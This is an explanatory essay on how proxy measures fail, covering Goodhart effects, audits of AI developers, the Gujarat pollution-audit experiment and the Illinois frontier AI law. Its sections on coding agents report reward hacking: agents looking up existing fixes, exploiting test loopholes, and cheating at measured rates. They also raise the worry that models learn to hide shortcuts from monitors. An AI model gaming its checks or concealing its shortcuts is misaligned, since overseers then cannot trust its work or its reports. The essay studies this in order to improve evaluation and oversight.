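The regressional mechanism operates even when everyone is honest, and a short calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose that each candidate's score is the sum of its true value and an error:

score = true value + error

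Let both be independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone picks a candidate that scored 4. The true value and the error have the same distribution, so neither is more likely than the other to account for the high score, and on average each contributes half. The expected true value is therefore 2. The general formula for normal distributions with an average of 0 is:

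expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

Here the expected true value is 4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2. If the errors are spread twice as widely, their variance is 4, and the expected true value falls to 4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.8.

Scores overstate candidates' true value, but picking by score still works. A candidate with a true value of 2 is better than about 98% of the others, and one that scored 10 would have an expected true value of 5.

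That reassurance depends on the shape of the errors. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are still uncommon but much less so than under a bell curve. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but thins out far more slowly at the sides. The next table keeps the true values normal and changes only the error:

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
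|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

With Cauchy errors, a candidate that scores 10 is probably worse than one that scores 2. Almost no candidate has a true value near 10, but errors that large are fairly common, so a huge score nearly always comes from a huge error. As selection for the score gets stronger, the expected true value approaches 0, the average for candidates picked at random.

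In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related result about training. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, hoping to stop it from exploiting errors in the reward. If those errors are heavy-tailed, a model can keep the penalty small and get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than it was at the start. If the errors are lighter-tailed, relaxing the penalty makes the model more useful, under suitable assumptions. They did not observe the catastrophic case, since the reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, but it is a possibility to check for.

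Coding tests usually give only a pass or a fail, so an error cannot grow without limit, but a loophole can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finding an honest solution at each attempt and a 1% chance of stumbling on a loophole. If it keeps trying until it passes, about 2% of its passes will come from the loophole. On a harder task, where the chance of an honest solution is only 0.1%, the same loophole will account for about 91% of the passes. Training the model on those passes would mostly teach it to use the loophole.

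### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

Researchers call this behaviour *reward hacking*. Developers now train coding models largely by reinforcement learning, using automatic checks as the reward, much as OpenAI once used the thumbs-up button. A model trained this way can learn to treat passing the check as the goal. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that evaluators therefore increasingly have to look for loopholes in their own tasks.

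One common way for agents to pass tests without solving the problem is to look up the answer. In its 2025 study, METR had to discard several runs in which the agent had found the human fix online. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it would not realistically have had, and gives SWE-bench Verified as an example. In July 2026, Scale Labs announced changes to the data in *SWE Atlas*, its set of coding benchmarks, because newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to look up the projects' existing fixes.

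The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates varied widely in December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the high end, with 50.9% and 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was at 8.0%.

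Such low rates in the best models are good evidence that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent has 100 independent opportunities, its chance of cheating at least once is about 55% at a rate of 0.8% per opportunity and about 98% at 4.1%.

The percentages depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. CheatBench put the chance of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, nearly three times Gray Swan's figure, 78% for Grok, and 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek. Both tests found far less cheating by Opus 5.5 than by Grok, so a large difference between models is probably meaningful, even though neither test's percentages would apply in an office.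 Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, said that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb cheating.

Measures of cheating are proxies too. In its report on trends in frontier AI, the UK's AI Security Institute treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor it uses to review what agents did may miss some instances. Mazeika worried that training may accidentally teach models to hide their shortcuts from monitors. A falling rate of detected cheating could then mean either that models are cheating less or that they are hiding it better.

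### Grading 2026 models by maintainers' standards

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated METR's blinded review with that year's models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark that applies standards maintainers wrote in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark with maintainers from 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task and listed what a patch must do before they would merge it.

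Some of these requirements are *blockers*, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Blockers can include correct behaviour and limits on which files a patch touches. Other criteria, such as readability, only raise or lower the score. The grading combines ordinary tests with checks aimed at faults in older benchmarks. An AI model adapts the tests when a patch uses a different function name, so that a good solution does not fail because of the name. The system also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there has not detected the bug.

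In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. It called the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. Under the maintainers' criteria, this was a reason not to merge the code.

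Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks and more blockers in October. The scores of some leading models fell, by very different amounts:

| Model | Previous version (1.1) | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

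A score of 45.5% includes partial credit for quality, so it does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. It also cannot be compared with METR's figures, because the tasks are different and much harder. Cognition has a commercial interest in showing that coding is difficult and that quality matters, but the new version did not benefit Cognition's own model. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the earlier version, notes that the benchmark gives zero to runs flagged for one kind of cheating, unfair use of the internet.

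FrontierCode uses tests and AI graders to apply its criteria, and no maintainer reads the patches. The result is therefore still a proxy for a maintainer's decision, though a closer one than a test suite alone. *SWE-Gate* (2026) similarly turns requirements that maintainers raised in real reviews, such as compatibility with existing code, into tests, and reports the results separately from whether the patch works. Many patches that worked did not meet these requirements.

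Even a maintainer's approval can be the wrong variable. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 patches that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement on the main workload, but nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. The tests that came with the patches were little help in catching this, because in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old, slow code. The maintainers had approved code that looked right to them, but they needed a speed measurement they could rerun themselves.

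## When outside reviewers catch the error

The maintainers who merged slow patches were independent of the coding agents, but they had not measured speed. *External review*, in which people outside the team running a monitor examine it or its results, often has the same weakness. Reviewers can check that the team took its measurements as it claimed, which is a *procedural review*, or whether those were the right measurements, which is a *validity review*.

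If two equally honest and skilled inspectors checked the half-frozen pork, the one who brought a second oven thermometer would confirm the cook's reading, and only the one who brought a meat probe could discover that the meat was raw.

### Repeating a test and questioning it

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes a related distinction for AI. The forum is an industry body of advanced AI developers. A *confirmatory assessment* examines the developer's own tests and the conclusions it drew from them. A *robustness assessment* examines the same safety claims using methods the outside assessor chooses.

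| Assessment | What the outsider does | What the outsider can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication (confirmatory) | Reruns the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Methodology review (confirmatory) | Asks whether the tests measure what the developer says they do | Mistakes in running the tests |
| Holistic review (confirmatory) | Follows the reasoning from the results to the safety claim | Differences between the documents and actual practice |
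| Open-ended assessment (robustness) | Tests the model with other methods | Whatever those methods leave out |
| Adversarial testing (robustness) | Tries to get round the safeguards | Attacks that the testers do not think of |

These categories do not quite match procedural and validity review, because methodology review counts as confirmatory but deals with construct validity. In one of the forum's examples, a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a biological weapon. In another, a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system, may measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out a real attack.

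A methodology reviewer can question whether a test measures the right thing but usually can't settle the question by reading documents. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about pathogens correctly, and its developer considers a score of 80 dangerous. An outsider reruns the test and gets 61. A methodology reviewer objects that the questions come from textbooks, while the danger is that the model could guide a beginner through laboratory work. To test this objection, the reviewer needs results from a trial in which beginners attempt a harmless but similar procedure with and without the model's help, or the freedom to run such a trial. If 5 out of 50 succeed without the model and 20 out of 50 succeed with it, the score of 60 was falsely reassuring.

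In the hospital case, both the Society of Actuaries and Obermeyer's group were independent of the manufacturer, but the actuaries judged the scores by the developers' own standard, cost. Only Obermeyer's group could have found the racial gap in health, because it had medical records to check the scores against. External validation of farm sensors more often resembles the actuaries' comparison, since it typically tests whether a collar records a cow's movements correctly on a new farm, without checking whether the cow is well.

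Replication is still worth doing because it can expose scoring mistakes or show that a small change in a prompt alters the result. It also gives outsiders some protection against a developer that misreports its results.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors may also have the right instrument but fail to report what it shows. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a scheme set up by the High Court there has required highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

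Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, though the rules included several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

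The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. For 2009 and 2010, 233 plants were randomly assigned to a new system, and the other 240 stayed under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
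| Back-checks | No regular checks | Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the rest |

The median back-check took place ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been told to expect it. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the plants were emitting:

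| Readings | According to auditors | According to back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Particles in boiler smoke within the legal limit, old system | 93% | 41% |
| Particles at 75–100% of the limit, old system | 73% | 19% |
| Particles at 75–100% of the limit, new system | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants within their limits, old system | 84.5% | 55.7% |

Auditors under the old system tended to report figures just below the limit. They also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checkers found, so even some clean plants seem to have received an invented figure. The old-system plants in this comparison were not a random sample, but that probably doesn't explain differences this large.

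Under the old system, auditors reported compliance for 28.8 percentage points more readings than the back-checks supported. The new system reduced this excess by 23.4 points, or 81%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one because it gave them better incentives.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

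About six months after the last audits, a survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had not filed audit reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of that fall was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of it. A few old-system plants had extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduced the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

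The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain why the rise was so small. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up. Anyone who judged the reform by the compliance rate alone would have missed most of its effect on pollution.

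The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, using strong assumptions about the damage that pollution does.

The experiment is strong evidence about how to make auditors truthful, at least for two years in one industry-heavy state. But it provides no evidence about how to make them notice a wrong variable, because the back-checkers measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods. If a dye factory released a poison that was not on the regulator's list and did not affect the listed readings, an honest auditor and an honest back-checker would both report that the plant was clean. The auditor would earn the bonus for agreeing with the back-checker and nothing extra for discovering the poison.

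Dilution could also have misled them. The legal limits applied to concentrations, which a plant can lower by adding clean water without releasing any less pollution. Duflo and colleagues found that the volume of waste water had not changed, so the lower concentrations meant plants were releasing less pollution. The bonus formula used only concentrations, so it would have given an auditor no reason to check the volume.

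### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

Auditors of AI companies need access that the companies control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves and how much the auditor had to take on trust. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have both experience of auditing and an interest in expanding it.

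| Level | Main access | Duration and rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Sending prompts to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off; a small amount of internal information | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; safety documents, decision records and samples of logs; interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
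| 3. High | All models and their inner workings, training data, and any relevant system, decision or member of staff | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

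The authors recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and they want the companies with the most advanced models to reach level 2 soon. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time of writing and level 4 infeasible.

They judged that auditing of this kind was not yet an established practice in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. They usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. Companies could influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used non-public information.

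METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits. British and American government institutes also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

A higher level mainly gives auditors more protection against incomplete or dishonest information. It does not guarantee that anyone has questioned the measures. In the paper's level 2 example, auditors reproduce a company's own capability tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. In its level 1 example, auditors find no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The level 1 conclusion is closer to what an outsider wants to know, even though it rests on less access.

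These are only examples, and a level 2 auditor would also attack the system in ways the company had not tried. The paper says auditors should define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's, and should protect construct validity. Readers of an audit would still need to know whether the auditor did this, because they could not tell from the level alone.

The authors also warn of *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An audit of a public chatbot may miss a riskier model that the company uses internally. A January audit may no longer apply after the system prompt changes in February. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when software lets a cautious model carry out a long series of actions. A company may protect its public service well but store its models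 insecurely.

### Access and security

Giving outside reviewers access to a model also creates risks. A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen. Auditors who want to know the worst a model could do may need a version with its safeguards removed, which is also among the most dangerous versions to share.

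The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. That limits leaks, but it also makes unexpected problems harder to find, because auditors who have to justify every document request in advance can ask only for evidence of problems they already suspect.

Companies can reduce the risk without refusing access. Auditors can work on company premises or monitored devices, and a company can show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. Secure computing environments can protect the model from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the company. OpenMined, which develops such software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in public use.

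Security is a weaker reason to refuse a methodology review than to refuse a replication. An assessor replicating a test needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Reviewing whether the test measures the right thing can start with its design and the reasons for choosing it, without access to the weights. Some documents that explain these choices are sensitive, since details of a weapons test or a safeguard could help an attacker. But a company can let a few vetted experts read a document more easily than it can give them access to a model.

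### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of frontier AI. Of the three, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment". Cooley (2026), another law firm, suggests that Illinois may have begun a phase in which governments want outside verification as well as disclosure.

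The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit rule applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

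Computing power is a proxy for how dangerous a model might be. A definition based on computing power would exclude a capable model that needed less of it to train. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by capability instead, because they consider it more directly related to risk.

The auditor must examine "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, while DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks. The words "this Section" support DLA Piper's narrower reading.

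That section requires a developer to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose such a risk. The Act does not specify the thresholds or the tests.

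An auditor can therefore check whether the framework covers the required subjects and whether the developer followed it. A developer whose weapons test measured only textbook knowledge could apparently pass if it described the test and used it as described. The Act does not forbid auditors from criticising the choice of test, but the audit duty does not clearly require them to consider it.

Some provisions leave room for a broader audit. The same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could argue that a company misleads the public if it calls a model safe on the basis of an invalid test. But the prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and many people who rely on a wrong variable do so in good faith. A developer could also promise validity reviews in its framework, and the auditor could then check whether it had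 done them.

Another section lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, if that law requires audits of their "assessment of catastrophic risks". This wording suggests that the legislators may have wanted audits to cover more than paperwork. The audits have not begun, so it is unclear how auditors will interpret their role.

The rules on independence address only part of the problem found in Gujarat. They bar the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and they bar fees that depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. The Act provides for neither random assignment nor back-checks. It does require the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so other experts may be able to spot a careless audit.

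Auditors must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

### The case against relying on outsiders

Outside reviewers may miss the same errors as insiders. After the valve fault at Three Mile Island in 1978, both the plant's owners and the regulator concentrated on electrical failures. AI evaluators and developers likewise use many of the same benchmarks. If two reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a fault and their errors are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. That figure could stay close to 30% if they use the same flawed test. A company therefore gains more from a reviewer with a different method, perhaps from a field such as safety engineering, than from another expert who uses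 the original test.

Insiders also know the system better. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside methods vary in quality and that few people combine skill in testing models with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. An outsider may spend weeks on a weakness that another safeguard already covers. Interviewing staff and letting the company correct factual errors before publication both help. But outsiders can also benefit from working apart from the company. Obermeyer's group contacted the manufacturer only after finishing its analysis, so the company had no opportunity to persuade the researchers that cost was the right standard.

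Auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit is a more serious difficulty. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. AI auditors would have few potential clients, and those who wrote a harsh report could lose future access as well as income. The Gujarat experiment shows that changing how auditors are paid can make them more honest. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at level 3.

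The Gujarat system would be hard to copy in AI. In the study's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, using standard methods that another team could repeat. AI has fewer qualified auditors and no agreed test for many risks, so a back-check could not always show who was right. Auditors also need time to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

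Outside reviewers often arrive late. The inquiries into Three Mile Island began after the core had been damaged, and an annual audit could easily miss a fault like Anthropic's routing error, which lasted about a month. Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring, reviews after major releases or incidents, and audit findings that expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Automated monitoring can catch a sudden fault, but it records only the variables someone has chosen.

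Delay matters less when reviewers check whether a measure is valid than when they look for faults, because an unsuitable measure may stay in use for years. Even so, the best time to review a test is before anyone relies on it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reviewing methodology early, while developers can still change the design.

An audit can also create false reassurance. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise less. A company that passes its Illinois audit may tell customers that independent experts have checked its safety, when the experts have checked only that it followed its own framework. The Act requires the auditor's report to describe the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed. If the company has not redacted that part, a customer who reads it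 should be able to tell whether the auditor questioned the tests or only confirmed that the company had run them.
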